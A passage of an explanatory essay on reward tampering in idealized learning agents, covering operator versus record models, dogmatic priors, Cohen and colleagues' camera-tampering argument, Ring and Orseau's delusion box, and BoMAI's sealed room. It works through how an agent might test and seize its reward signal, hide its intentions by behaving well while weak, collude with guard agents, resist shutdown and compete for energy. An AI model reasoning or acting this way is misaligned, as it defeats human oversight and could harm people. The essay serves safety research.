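| A reward of 1 and nothing else | About 0.5 | About 0.5 | 9 to 1 for the operator model |
| A reward of 1, and that the operator gave a 0 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 111 to 1 for the record model |
| A reward of 1, that the operator gave a 0, and that the cell holds a 1 | 0.000001 | 1 | 111,000 to 1 for the record model |

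In the first case there is no discrepancy as far as the agent can tell. It supposes that the operator liked the answer.

In the second case, the result depends on the probability each model assigns to a mismatch. The record model has to account for the cell holding a 1 when the operator gave a 0, and the table assumes that it gives such a fault a probability of one in a thousand. If that probability were one in a million, both models would give the reward the same probability, and the odds would stay at 9 to 1. Seeing the cell removes this difficulty, because the record model then only has to predict the reward given the fault.

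The agent also needs a reliable report of the score. Suppose it learns the score only from a comment the operator types, and these comments are wrong one time in a thousand, while memory faults occur one time in a million. If the comment gives the score as 0 but the reward is 1, by far the most likely explanation is that the operator gave a 1 and typed the wrong comment. Both models allow for that mistake, so the discrepancy barely changes the odds between them, even if the agent can read the cell. A discrepancy is strong evidence only if the agent is less likely to observe one by mistake than the memory is to fail.

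Designers could therefore slow the drift toward the record model by letting the agent see the two numbers only through the reward. But this would hide the evidence, and the record model would keep its existing weight.

### Operator models that allow for faults

An operator model could also include random faults, so that the reward equals the operator's score except that at each step, with probability 0.001, a fault replaces it with another number. Suppose the agent can see the score but not the cell, and in the record model the cell goes wrong at the same rate and in the same way. Then the two models give every fault the same probability, and the odds stay at 9 to 1 however many faults occur. Like random typing errors, such faults do not harm the agent's plans.

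The operator model does worse if the agent can also see the cell. The record model then predicts exactly when the reward will differ from the score, while the operator model predicts only how often. One fault turns odds of 9 to 1 for the operator model into 111 to 1 against it, and a second turns them into 111,000 to 1. Steps without faults also lower its odds, because it gives a matching reward a probability of 0.999, while the record model gives it 1. A thousand such steps in a row reduce odds of 9 to 1 to about 3.3 to 1.

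An operator model needs a more specific exception to keep fitting the data however many visible faults occur. It could define reward as the operator's score unless the hardware fails by accident, in which case reward is whatever the cell holds. This version makes the same predictions as the record model about every accident and differs only about deliberate tampering. It resembles the feature Yudkowsky worried about, "reward that I did not tamper with".

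The exception makes the model longer, and a prior like Solomonoff's gives longer models less weight. If the exception takes ten extra bits to write down, it divides the model's prior weight by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If the plain operator model starts at 9 to 1 over the record model, the version with the exception starts at about 114 to 1 under it. Accidents rule out the plain model but don't change the odds between the other two. So even here, the prior rather than the data decides between a model that would lead the agent to tamper and one that would not.

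### Which model is true if someone can alter the memory

If no sequence of actions could lead to a change in the cell, the operator model and the record model are equivalent, so both are true. The 2019 safety argument covers this case because $\mu$ can stand for any perfectly accurate model.

If some action could lead to a change in the cell, only the record model is true. The theorems are then bad for the designers, because the result that protects the weight of the true environment protects the record model but not the operator model.

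This helps explain the 2019 paper's assumption, stated in half a sentence, that nobody has tampered with the computer running the algorithm. Cohen and colleagues say that all results in computer science share this assumption. Usually it means that a proof about a program applies only while the program runs as written, but in their argument it also affects what the true environment is.

Suppose the agent could persuade the operator to start a process after leaving the room, and the process later changed the reward stored for that episode. The reward would then depend on events in the outside world caused by the agent's actions, so the true environment would not be benign by the paper's definition. But the safety theorem assumes that any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than the true environment. Since the true environment is perfectly accurate, it would have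 to need more memory than itself, which is impossible. The theorem can therefore apply only if such tampering is impossible.

The assumption applies to the real computer and does not limit the agent's beliefs. BoMAI can run on a machine that nobody will tamper with and still give weight to a model in which tampering would increase reward. The 2019 paper relies on BoMAI's prior, which penalizes models for the memory they use, to keep such a model from becoming the MAP model.

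### Priors that stop the agent from finding out

Whether a curious agent corrects its mistakes about untried actions by trying them depends on its prior. Leike and Hutter (2015) observe in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't. They construct priors under which AIXI behaves very badly, even though each prior gives positive weight to every computable environment.

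Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic prior" can make AIXI follow almost any rule. Given a computable policy $\pi$ and an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$, they define an environment that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. After the first departure from $\pi$, the environment gives a reward of 0 forever, which they call hell. They then build a new mixture that puts nearly all its weight on this environment and the rest on $\xi$, in a ratio of 1 to $\varepsilon$.

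While the agent follows $\pi$, the two components make identical predictions, so no experience changes their ratio. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and value runs from 0 to 1, the environment with the hell has a weight of about 0.91 and $\xi$ has about 0.09. The agent can then expect at most about 0.09 from departing from $\pi$, because departing is worth nothing in the hell environment and at most 1 under $\xi$. It will therefore depart only when its prospects under $\pi$ are already very poor, at 0.1 or less.

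The merging theorems still hold for this agent. It may predict everything that happens to it perfectly, but it never finds out that the hell doesn't exist. In the typed-score example, $\pi$ could be a policy of printing honest answers and never touching the memory, in which case the designers might welcome the dogma. It could equally be a policy of printing nonsense. A prior might also predict hell if the agent asks the operator for the contents of the cell, so the agent would never request the evidence that separates the two models.

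A second construction, the "indifference prior", applies to an agent that cares only about its first $m$ steps. Every program that generates an environment must begin with a key of $m$ random bits, which scrambles the agent's first $m$ actions before they reach the environment. Averaged over all keys, every sequence of actions leads to the same distribution of rewards. All policies then look equally good, so AIXI's actions depend on how it breaks ties.

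Leike and Hutter concede that the second prior is unnatural, since it allows no program shorter than $m$ bits. Both priors depend on the choice of universal Turing machine, the idealized computer that fixes how long each program is. This choice matters little for pure prediction, because switching machines changes the bounds on errors only by a constant. Leike and Hutter show that there is no such guarantee for an agent that acts. An agent can avoid the situation in which its prediction would have failed, so it may never learn from the error as a forecaster would.

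Proposed remedies add something to plain Bayesian planning, such as a separate exploration component or a bias toward optimism. BoMAI's mentor episodes serve a similar purpose. Exploration can also distinguish the operator model from the record model, but an agent that deliberately tests them may have to tamper with its reward.

### When the truth is missing from the class

Every result so far assumes that the true environment is in the agent's model class. Hutter disputes the claim that MDL works without this condition. He says that MDL can still be used, but that it predicts well only if the true environment is at least close to some model in the class.

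Without such a model, more data can make an agent certain of something false. Suppose the agent has only two models. In one, the operator gives a short answer a score of 1 with probability 0.8, and in the other with probability 0.4. The real probability is 0.6. Each score of 1 doubles the odds in favour of the first model, and each score of 0 divides them by three. When 60% of scores are 1, the odds slowly fall. After enough scores, the agent will be almost certain that the probability is 0.4, and its predictions will stay off by 0.2.

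The designers therefore cannot solve the problem by leaving record models out of the class. If someone can alter the memory, the record model is the true environment, and the convergence theorems require the true environment to be in the class. The agent would still have to account for any faults it saw, using whichever remaining model assigned them the highest probability. That might be an operator model with an error term, or a model nobody had thought about, in which reward follows a feature closer to the cell than the designers would like. The designers would have to recognize such a model to exclude it, and a world-model need not contain anything a person would recognize.

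### An agent inside the world it models

The theory so far also treats the agent as separate from its environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, the 2025 work on Bayesian agents, drops that separation. Its agents hold beliefs about whole universes, including their own policies and learning processes, and predict their own actions as well as their observations.

The first result is that the classical theorem still holds. The agent's predictions converge to the true distribution if its class contains the true universe, a condition known as a grain of truth. As before, the world need not be stationary, and the effects of its past need not fade.

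The grain of truth condition is harder to satisfy here than in the classical setting because the true universe contains the agent, and the class of universes the agent reasons about has to include that one. If there are other agents of the same kind, each has to predict the others while they predict it. The paper uses reflective oracles to define a class that includes every computable universe and satisfies the condition. Reflective oracles are idealized devices that answer questions about what programs will do, even when those programs consult the same oracle. No physical computer could run this construction.

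An embedded agent that predicts its own actions can learn about the world from what it chooses to do. A classical agent can't, because its policy cancels out of Bayes' rule. In the typed-score example, suppose the embedded agent expects to tamper one time in ten in universes where reward follows the cell, and never in universes where reward follows the operator. Each honest answer is then slight evidence that reward follows the operator. Ten honest answers would raise the odds of this from 9:1 to about 26:1, even though every score matched its record. This result depends entirely on how the prior connects the agent's behaviour to the rest of the universe, and a different connection could move the odds the other way.

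The paper proves that when several such agents interact, their behaviour converges, to within a small error, to what it calls a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including its beliefs about itself. The policy can therefore rest on a false belief about an action the agent never takes. For example, an agent that leaves the memory cell alone because it expects no reward from changing it could be in such an equilibrium, whether or not that expectation is correct.

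## When the agent can test the hypotheses itself

An agent may have to wait a long time for a memory chip to fail and reveal what its reward depends on, but it can also run a test itself. In 2022, Cohen and colleagues argued that a sufficiently advanced agent would do this, that the result would favour the model its designers do not want, and that the agent would then intervene in the provision of its own reward. Such intervention is also called wireheading.

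### A box, a camera and two models

Their example removes the hardest part of the designers' job. A magic box displays how good the world is as a fraction, between 0 and 1, of how good it could be. By stipulation, the box is never wrong. The designers point a camera at the box, a character-recognition program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. As in the typed-score example, the agent has to learn which actions raise the number.

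Two hypotheses explain the rewards equally well. Reward equals the number the box displays in the distal model, and the number the camera captures in the proximal model. These correspond to the operator model and the record model, respectively. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview about the article, Cohen explains that "proximal" means closer to the agent's own computation. He adds that the two models belong to a larger class, which also includes one where reward equals the number sent down the wire after character recognition.

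The box has to be perfect to rule out the common explanation that an agent misbehaves because its designers rewarded the wrong thing. Cohen dislikes the common term "specification gaming" for such misbehavior because it suggests that more careful thought about the reward would have prevented the problem. Here the designers have measured exactly what they care about, but the measurement still has to reach the agent through some physical channel, and the agent may be able to interfere with that channel.

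An agent that was sure of the distal model would try to improve the world, because that would raise the number on the box. Under the proximal model, holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the lens gives the same reward as a perfect world.

### A slip of paper

Suppose the box displays 0.4. The agent writes 0.9 on a slip of paper and puts it between the box and the camera. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.4 and the proximal model predicts 0.9. The camera records the number on the paper, so the agent receives 0.9. If each model assigns a one-in-a-million chance to a reward that contradicts it, this single test multiplies the odds in favour of the proximal model by about a million. Odds of 99 to 1 against it become about 10,000 to 1 in favour.

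Whatever the agent does to the box, the paper or the lighting, its reward is the number that came through the camera, so no version of the experiment can give the opposite result. The agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself was what satisfied its designers, and, as Cohen and colleagues put it, "no observation can refute that".

This protection applies to whichever model follows the reward source. If the character-recognition program misreads a 7 as a 1, the agent gets evidence for the model that follows the program's output and against the one that follows the camera.

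A deliberate test can also distinguish between models that accidents cannot. An operator model that makes an exception for accidental faults fits every accident as well as the record model does. In the equivalent model here, reward equals the number on the box unless something blocks the camera by accident. This model predicts a reward of 0.4 when the agent holds up its own slip of paper, so the test counts against it as heavily as against the plain distal model. Widening the exception to cover deliberate interference too would produce a model that predicts the same rewards as the proximal model in every situation and recommends the same actions.

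### The six assumptions

The argument holds only if the agent thinks of both models, cares which is right, runs the test and acts on the result. In the interview, Cohen goes through six assumptions. The first four lead to the test, and the last two lead from there to its consequences for people.

| Assumption | Step it supports |
|---|---|
| A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as people do | The agent considers the proximal model, since people have thought of it |
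| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | The agent sees a reason to find out which model is right |
| It has no strong bias toward the distal model | The proximal model has enough weight to affect the plan |
| Experiments are cheap | The test is worth what it costs |
| With a rich enough range of actions, taking over the world is probably possible | The agent has some way to secure its reward for good |
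| A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one in any contest it is possible to win | People cannot stop it |

Cohen defends the first assumption with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, each 50 times. To do well, the agent has to use the first few plays of each game to guess what earns points and test its guesses, so that it can apply what it learns in the remaining plays. He thinks many economically valuable jobs have this structure. His claim is about what competence requires, so it doesn't depend on whether the designers programmed the agent to form hypotheses or it learned to do so in training.

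He is less certain that agents will explore rationally. He has designed an agent that violates this second assumption, but he expects normal progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it unless somebody makes a special effort to avoid that.

How plausible the assumption about bias is depends heavily on the task. For a chess program, "reward comes from winning at chess" is a short hypothesis, while the proximal alternative has to include Earth, a computer that simulates the game, and a physical process that scores it. Cohen considers this alternative so much more complex that a rational agent would spend no time on it, and it is hard to see how the agent could test it with chess moves. An agent whose work already requires a detailed understanding of cameras and computers needs very little more to represent the proximal model. The assumption is therefore most plausible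 for agents with broad jobs in the physical world. It is still an assumption about the prior, and the argument does not establish how much weight any particular agent would give the two models.

An agent could also become certain of the distal model for no good reason. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a survey of how AI agents might escape human control, describes a well-known case of such a mistake. An agent learned to collect a coin at the end of a video-game level, but when the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The survey calls this goal misgeneralization and suggests that reward tampering can be seen as another instance.

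Cohen argues that the agent in the video game committed to one of two hypotheses that both fit its experience. A more open-minded agent would have tried one, looked at the reward and corrected itself, provided that it still received rewards after training. He expects agents that cannot do this to be less capable. In his view, an agent that tampers with its camera, unlike the video game agent, has not misgeneralized, because it has correctly worked out where its reward comes from.

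### What the agent stands to gain

Whether the agent acts on a hypothesis it considers unlikely depends on the stakes. Suppose a mixture planner gives the proximal model a weight of 0.01 and the distal model 0.99. Under the proximal model, tampering with the camera would gain 100 units of reward. Under the distal model it would cost 0.5, because the agent would neglect its work for a while, notice that its reward had not gone up, and stop. The expected change in reward is

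$$0.01 \times 100 - 0.99 \times 0.5 = 1 - 0.495 = 0.505$$

so the agent tampers, even though it is 99% sure that it will gain nothing. A MAP planner adopts the distal model, expects to lose 0.5, and leaves the camera alone. With these stakes, a mixture planner tampers whenever the proximal model has a weight above about 0.005.

A test that sacrifices little reward lowers that threshold. Suppose the agent can give up 0.01 of reward to hold up the slip of paper briefly, then go further only if the reward matches the paper. The expected gain is now 0.01 × 100 − 0.01 = 0.99, almost double. The agent will test any hypothesis with a weight above 0.0001, which is one-fiftieth of the weight it would need to gamble without testing. A MAP planner won't run the test, but an accident could still make the proximal model the most probable one.

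How far ahead the agent looks matters as much as the weight. Suppose the gain of 100 comes from an extra 0.5 at each of the next 200 steps. An agent that counts only its next five rewards would gain 2.5, and 0.01 × 2.5 is far less than 0.495. Tampering increases expected reward only if the agent looks more than 99 steps ahead. Cohen concedes that the argument doesn't apply to a sufficiently short-sighted agent, and the article reviews such agents as one of several remedies.

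### Tests that cost too much or cannot be undone

Suppose the agent expects 80 units from its ordinary work, and there is a 10% chance that somebody will see the slip of paper and switch the agent off for good. The expected loss is 8 and the expected gain is 0.9 × 0.01 × 100, or 0.9, so the agent doesn't run the test. Cohen answers that an ingenious agent can usually find an experiment that puts little reward at risk. This is easy to believe of a slip of paper in an empty room, but less obvious for a program whose operators read a log of every command, so how well the fourth assumption holds depends partly on how closely people watch.

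Now suppose the agent can alter the signal only by rewiring the camera, which it can't undo and which would lose it 5 units if the distal model is true. The expected loss is 4.95 against an expected gain of 1, and the agent holds back unless the proximal model has a weight of at least 0.048. It can still wait for an accident. Suppose that, if the proximal model is true, a visible fault will reveal this while 90 of the 100 units are still available. Waiting is then worth 0.01 × 90, or 0.9, with no risk. The agent would do its ordinary work until the fault occurred and then rewire the camera, so making tampering irreversible would delay it without removing the reason for it.

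Designers might try to make the proximal model less probable instead. One of the podcast's hosts suggested holding paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that these numbers do not count. Cohen pictures this as a button that means "this is not your real reward". But the data still don't refute a slightly amended proximal model, such as "reward is what the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button".

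The amendment does make the model longer, and under a prior that penalizes length, ten extra bits would reduce its weight from 0.01 to about 0.00001. The expected gain from tampering then falls to about 0.001, less than the reward lost by running the slip-of-paper test. Cohen thinks enough such complications might lead an agent to disregard the proximal model, and he would like researchers to investigate this. But a larger possible gain from tampering requires a larger penalty. If the agent's horizon is long enough for tampering to gain 10 million units, the same weight gives an expected gain of about 100, and the test is worthwhile again.

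### The delusion box

More than a decade earlier, Ring and Orseau had reached a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), they used a thought experiment to examine what different idealized agents would do if they could rewrite their own inputs. They placed a "delusion box" between the agent and its environment. Each action has two parts, one that affects the environment as usual and one that is a program for the box. The box runs that program on whatever the environment sends and passes the output to the agent. At the start, the program leaves everything unchanged.

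Ring and Orseau considered four agents, all modelled on AIXI and differing in what they value and how far ahead they look. The reinforcement-learning agent values the reward in its input, so it programs the box to output a reward of 1 forever. If $\bar r$ is the average reward that the agent expects without using the box, it will start using the box at the latest when its probability that the box exists satisfies

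$$P(DB) > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

For an agent that expects to earn 0.8 honestly, this threshold is 0.83. That is much higher than the 0.005 in the camera example because Ring and Orseau assume the worst case for a mistake. If the box exists, using it gains 0.2 per step, but if it doesn't, the agent may give up a reward of 1 and receive nothing. If a mistake lost less reward, the agent would act at a much lower probability.

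The goal-seeking agent values observation sequences that indicate success, and prefers to see one sooner, so it uses the box to produce the shortest such sequence. If that takes 3 steps and reaching the goal without the box takes 10, a 2⁻⁷ (about 0.8%) chance that the box works is enough to make it worth using. The prediction-seeking agent values correct predictions of its next input, so it programs the box to output something easy to predict and no longer observes the world.

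Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaves as its designers intended. It values observations that rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible. Watching the output of a program it wrote itself teaches it little, so it goes back to the real environment. Ring and Orseau argue this for an ideal version that already knows the true environment, and expect the learning version to act similarly. The result may be limited, because *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) attaches conditions to it, including that the program cannot generate every observation at random with equal probability. Random noise is never predictable, so an agent that seeks surprise might prefer it to the real environment.

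Ring and Orseau present their results as statements with arguments, not as theorems, and *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), an early response, notes that the arguments are not complete proofs. The result for the reinforcement-learning agent, though, follows mostly from the agent's definition, because its utility is the reward it receives after any alteration by the box. The same is true of the software demonstration in *AIXIjs*, where one tile in a grid lets the agent replace every future reward with the largest whole number that JavaScript handles safely, about 10¹⁶. The accompanying text describes using the tile as, almost by definition, the most rational thing for a reward maximizer to do.

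The definition doesn't explain how the agent comes to believe that altering its input would count. Ring and Orseau assume that it has already explored enough to give the delusion box a high enough probability for their argument. Cohen and colleagues try to explain this belief. Their agent starts with data that leave its goal ambiguous. One possibility is that reward follows the box's number, in which case covering the camera achieves nothing. They derive the agent's interest in the camera from its need to form hypotheses, the weight it gives them and the result of a test.

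The derivation is useful to designers because each of its steps can fail. If an agent values its input by definition, the only defence is to keep it away from the delusion box. If the agent has to learn that its reward follows the camera, designers can also try to change its prior, its horizon or its way of exploring.

### From one camera to the world's energy

An agent can still be dangerous after it covers its camera. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes an agent that is rewarded when its camera detects a smile, so it glues a photograph of a smiling person onto the lens. The article compares the result to heroin addiction, except that the agent's reasoning is unimpaired. The agent can still plan, and it now has a reason to act against anyone who might remove the photograph.

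Ring and Orseau had made a version of this point in the second half of their paper, where the environment can rewrite the agent's program. In the simple case they analyse, the agent either keeps its original program or becomes a "simpleton" that always sets the delusion box to output 0. An agent that has set its reward to 1 forever can lose reward only by becoming the simpleton, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent that aims only to preserve its own code.

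Such caution can also prevent learning. Ring and Orseau describe a survival agent in an environment that deletes the agent's program for one step whenever it takes a certain action. Once the agent considers such an environment probable enough, it never takes that action again, much like an agent with a dogmatic prior. Similarly, an agent might never test its reward if it expected the test to lead to its deletion.

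In The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter extend the argument from survival to competition for energy. The agent's goal is for the camera to see a 1 at every future step. Asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans could all interfere, and more energy can always reduce the risk a little further. The agent would therefore compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth to fortify its camera. If it can gain that much power, and if sufficiently advanced agents beat people in direct competition, people would have no energy left to live on.

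The podcast's hosts doubted that anyone would go to such lengths to stop a comet. Cohen replied that people feel that using energy is bad in itself, but that an agent that only maximizes reward has no such feeling and nobody has a clear way to build it in. The agent would use more energy if doing so reduced the chance of losing its reward over the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million.

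This reply shows that the agent has no reason of its own to save energy, but not quite that it would use all of it, because construction has risks too. Suppose the agent discounts the future so that everything still to come is worth 100 units. Reducing the risk from one in a million to one in ten million is then worth at most 0.00009 units. A one-in-a-million chance that the building work itself destroys the camera would lower the expected value by 0.0001 units, so the agent would do better to stop. Cohen uses similar reasoning when he says that an agent almost certain of maximal reward would become wary of doing things nobody has done before. Even so, an agent could stop well short of using all the energy and still leave too little for agriculture.

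### Easier hacks and off switches

One of the hosts asked why an agent able to build a comet defence wouldn't just edit a few lines of its own code instead. Cohen distinguished changing the goal from changing the signal. If the agent rewrote its code to pursue something else, the camera would not record higher numbers, so an agent with the proximal model has no reason to do it. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which cites the 2022 article as an analysis of a limiting case, reports a related conclusion from 2016 by Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter. They concluded that self-modification is harmless if the agent judges possible futures by its current utility function.

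If the agent's model treats the number in memory as the reward, setting that number to its maximum would work, but Cohen argues that it would not work for long. People would notice that the agent had stopped doing its job and would shut it down, perhaps the next day. The agent may well try this easy hack first, but if it has a long horizon, it also needs to stop people from reversing the hack.

The other host then asked whether the threat of interference alone explained the danger, since an agent that pursued exactly the right goal would also prefer not to be switched off. Cohen agreed that such an agent might seek power. With the magic box, however, it would do so only in ways that made the world better, because it wants the box's number to be high and the box is never wrong. If the reward instead measures a certain person's satisfaction, an agent with the distal model has a reason to hold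 back, because that person would probably not be satisfied with a takeover. Under the proximal model, the person's opinion of the takeover does not matter once the agent controls the signal. The danger therefore comes from a reward that follows the signal together with an ability to seize that signal.

### Other agents as guards

People might set other advanced agents to watch the first one. Cohen thinks this fails because any guards clever enough to be useful would also take control of their own rewards if they could. The most advanced agent could offer to run a program that secures maximal reward for all of them forever if the others don't raise the alarm. Two agents of equal ability would also have little reason to fight, since a single defence against comets would protect both.

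The guard has to find the offer credible, and Cohen's account assumes that it does. Suppose a guard earns 0.9 per step by doing its job. Accepting the offer would earn it 1 per step if the other agent keeps its promise and 0 if it doesn't. The guard should accept only if it thinks the promise is more than 90% likely to hold, and it may be unable to check a program written by an agent much more capable than itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* supports Cohen's general expectation that agents could collude without anyone programming them to, because colluding serves their goals. But it also says that agents with conflicting goals need much more study.

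One host proposed making the conflict permanent by giving a guard the goal of thwarting the other agent. Cohen compares this to two people throwing basketballs at the same hoop from opposite sides, hoping the balls collide above it every time. Sooner or later one of them slips. If both agents act mainly by sending text to people, for example, the first to lose people's trust loses most of its influence. He offers this as an intuition and doesn't claim to have proved it. The other agent might also be the one that slips, which would favour the guard.

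### Agents that are not yet strong enough

The fifth assumption is the hardest to assess. When a host pointed out that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed, Cohen agreed that it is very hard. The assumption requires only that some sequence of available actions would succeed, but the argument also depends on a sufficiently advanced agent probably finding that sequence. Neither claim follows from the theory of reward learning. It is also unclear how advanced the agent would have to be. Cohen thinks it's possible, but unlikely, that such agents are 80 years away.

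He doubts that a somewhat weaker agent would cause a smaller version of the catastrophe. If the agent expects people to switch it off for anything that looks bad, it can get more long-term reward by continuing to work than by tampering visibly. Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence about what the agent would do with more power, since an agent that believes the proximal model could behave just like one that believes the distal model.

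In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) extend the concern from reinforcement learners to long-term planning agents in general. They argue that testing is unlikely to reveal the dangerous tendencies of sufficiently capable agents, and conclude that governments should not permit developers to build such agents and should tightly control the resources needed to build them.

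## A prior that penalizes memory

The agent in the camera example gains from tampering because it counts rewards far into the future and can act on the world outside its computer. Three years before that article, Cohen and colleagues designed BoMAI, an agent meant to have no reason to act on the outside world. It counts only the reward of the current episode, and its computer is in a sealed room with the operator. They found that the agent could still believe that outside events affect its reward, even with the sealed room, so they gave it a prior that penalizes world-models for the memory they use.

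### The room and the mentor

Each episode has $m$ steps, in which BoMAI and the operator exchange text and scores as in the typed-score example. To leave through the room's only door, the operator must press a button that ends the episode, sets the reward for every remaining step to 0, and then opens the door.

BoMAI can act on the outside world only through the operator, who would have to leave the room to carry out any plan for gaining power there. By then the episode would be over and BoMAI would have received all the rewards it was trying to maximize, so the plan would gain it nothing. Cohen and colleagues call an agent with no incentive to shape the outside world "unambitious".

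This argument requires a room that no information can leave during an episode. An appendix to the 2019 paper describes a glass box for the operator inside two concrete boxes, with a near-vacuum between layers. A metal cage around the outside blocks radio signals. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, a safety mechanism erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole setup. Cohen and colleagues think a nation or a large company could afford this. In the forum discussion *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, one commenter called the engineering thorough but still would not trust the box with a superintelligent system, because the system might find a channel that nobody knows about.

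The human mentor takes over an episode with probability

$$p_{exp} = \min\{1,\ \eta \cdot \mathrm{IG}\}$$

where IG is the information BoMAI expects to gain from it, about both the world and the mentor's habits, and $\eta$ is a constant that the designers choose. Cohen explained on the forum why the agent does not explore by itself. A curious enough agent would have to try killing everyone, just to make sure that this was not a hidden way to earn reward.

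Four theorems describe how well this agent learns. They all assume that the true environment and the mentor's true policy, $\pi^h$, have positive prior weight. Theorem 1 limits how much BoMAI relies on the mentor:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i p_{exp}(i)^2\right] \le \frac{\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\pi^h)\,w(\mu)}$$

Here $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$ is the entropy of the prior, which measures the agent's initial uncertainty. The square appears because BoMAI asks for the mentor with a probability proportional to the information it expects to gain, and gains that information only if the mentor takes over. The expected gain from an episode is therefore at least $p_{exp}^2/\eta$, and the expected gains from all episodes add up to at most $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$. The bound is finite but can be enormous. For example, it is about 6 × 10¹⁹ if both weights are 2⁻³⁰ and the numerator is 50.

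Theorems 2 to 4 are the convergence results already described. The MAP model becomes accurate about both the mentor's actions and BoMAI's own, and BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

### Rewards set in silicon

The argument about the room assumes that nothing can change an episode's rewards once the episode ends. But the rewards are numbers in a computer's memory ("set in silicon", as Cohen and colleagues put it), and the computer is still there after the operator leaves. An advanced agent might consider whether it could trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that would later change the memory cell holding its reward.

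None of the four theorems rules this out, because the predictions of the operator model and the record model differ only for tricks of this kind, which the agent has not tried.

Cohen and colleagues also drew a causal diagram of the setup, in which no path leads from an episode's actions through the outside world to that episode's rewards. But the diagram describes the real room, while BoMAI plans with its own model of the room, which may contain such a path. They conclude that "nice" properties of a causal diagram do not guarantee a "nice" agent. Since the agent's experience may never distinguish the two models, the designers have to use the prior to favour the operator model.

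### A machine with two phases

In BoMAI's model class, every world-model is a Turing machine, an idealized computer that follows a finite table of rules and reads and writes symbols on tapes. One tape supplies the agent's actions and another supplies random bits. The machine writes its predicted observations and rewards on an output tape. It also has two tapes for intermediate work, one with $\ell$ cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and one of unlimited length.

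The machine alternates between two phases, which correspond to the periods when the door is closed and when it may be open.

| Part of the machine | During an episode | Between episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Output tape | The machine writes observations and rewards | Frozen |
| Working tape with $\ell$ cells | Available | Available |
| Unlimited working tape | Frozen | Available |

Suppose the operator goes home, reads a newspaper and comes back with a different opinion. A model can simulate all of this on the unlimited tape between episodes, then copy whatever matters onto the short tape before the next episode starts. During the episode it has to keep track only of the room, and a finite tape is enough because the room has finitely many states. The models have an unlimited tape so that the class contains the true environment, in which the operator's mood on Tuesday may depend on anything that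 happened in the world on Monday.

This arrangement makes some models need more memory than others. The machine has to write the reward for each step before it reads the next action, while the episode is still going on. A model in which a later event changes that reward must therefore simulate the operator leaving, the process he starts and the effect of that process on the memory cell in advance, all on the short tape. The operator model can wait until the episode is over to simulate changes in the outside world.

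The prior then charges for the length of the short tape. If $p_k$ is the weight given to the $k$-th machine's rules, its version with $\ell$ cells has a weight proportional to

$$p_k\,\beta^{\ell}$$

where $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. With $\beta$ at one half, ten extra cells divide a model's prior weight by 1,024. With $\beta$ at one thousandth, they divide it by 10³⁰.

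### From the penalty to the safety theorem

Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if its rewards follow a feature of the world whose value, at every step of an episode, does not causally depend on outside events caused by that episode's actions. The operator model is benign because the operator types each score before the door opens. A model is not benign if its rewards follow a number that someone outside can still change as a result of the agent's actions.

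Lemma 1 concerns memory alone. Write $\mathrm{Space}(\nu)$ for the number of cells on a model's short tape and $\hat\nu^{(i)}$ for the MAP model in episode $i$. Then

$$\lim_{\beta \to 0}\ \inf_{\pi}\ P^{\pi}_{\mu}\left[\exists i_0\ \forall i > i_0:\ \mathrm{Space}(\hat\nu^{(i)}) \le \mathrm{Space}(\mu)\right] = 1$$

Whatever policy the agent follows, the MAP model will probably stop using more memory than the true environment at some point. The designers can bring that probability as close to 1 as they like by making $\beta$ small enough. The proof follows.

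1. Call a model heavy if it has more cells than $\mu$. Merge all the heavy models into a single model, $\rho$, which predicts with their weighted average and has their combined prior weight.
2. Whenever a heavy model is the MAP model, it has at least as much posterior weight as $\mu$. So does $\rho$, because it includes that model.
3. By Bayes' rule, this requires the data's probability under $\rho$, divided by their probability under $\mu$, to be at least $w(\mu)/w(\rho)$.
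4. If $\mu$ is true, the probability that this ratio reaches a number $c$ again and again without end is at most $1/c$.
5. As $\beta$ shrinks, $w(\mu)/w(\rho)$ grows without limit, because every heavy model's weight contains at least one more factor of $\beta$ than the weight of $\mu$. The probability that heavy models keep returning as the MAP model therefore goes to zero.

The paper also claims the converse of the second step, that $\rho$ does not rank highest when the MAP model is light. This is wrong in general, though the proof doesn't use it. For example, ten heavy models with a weight of 0.06 each together outweigh a single light model with a weight of 0.4.

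Cohen and colleagues introduce the Space Requirements Assumption to connect memory with benign models, since Lemma 1 does not mention causes or the outside world. A model is $\varepsilon$-accurate from some episode on if its probability for any future event differs from the true one by at most $\varepsilon$, provided that the agent follows its actual policy. The assumption is that, for small enough $\varepsilon$ and with probability 1, every $\varepsilon$-accurate model that is not benign uses more memory than $\mu$. The intuition is that an accurate model has to simulate the room, and simulating the outside world as well takes extra cells.

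Theorem 5 follows:

$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P^{\pi^B}_{\mu}\left[\exists i_0\ \forall i > i_0:\ \hat\nu^{(i)} \text{ is benign}\right] = 1$$

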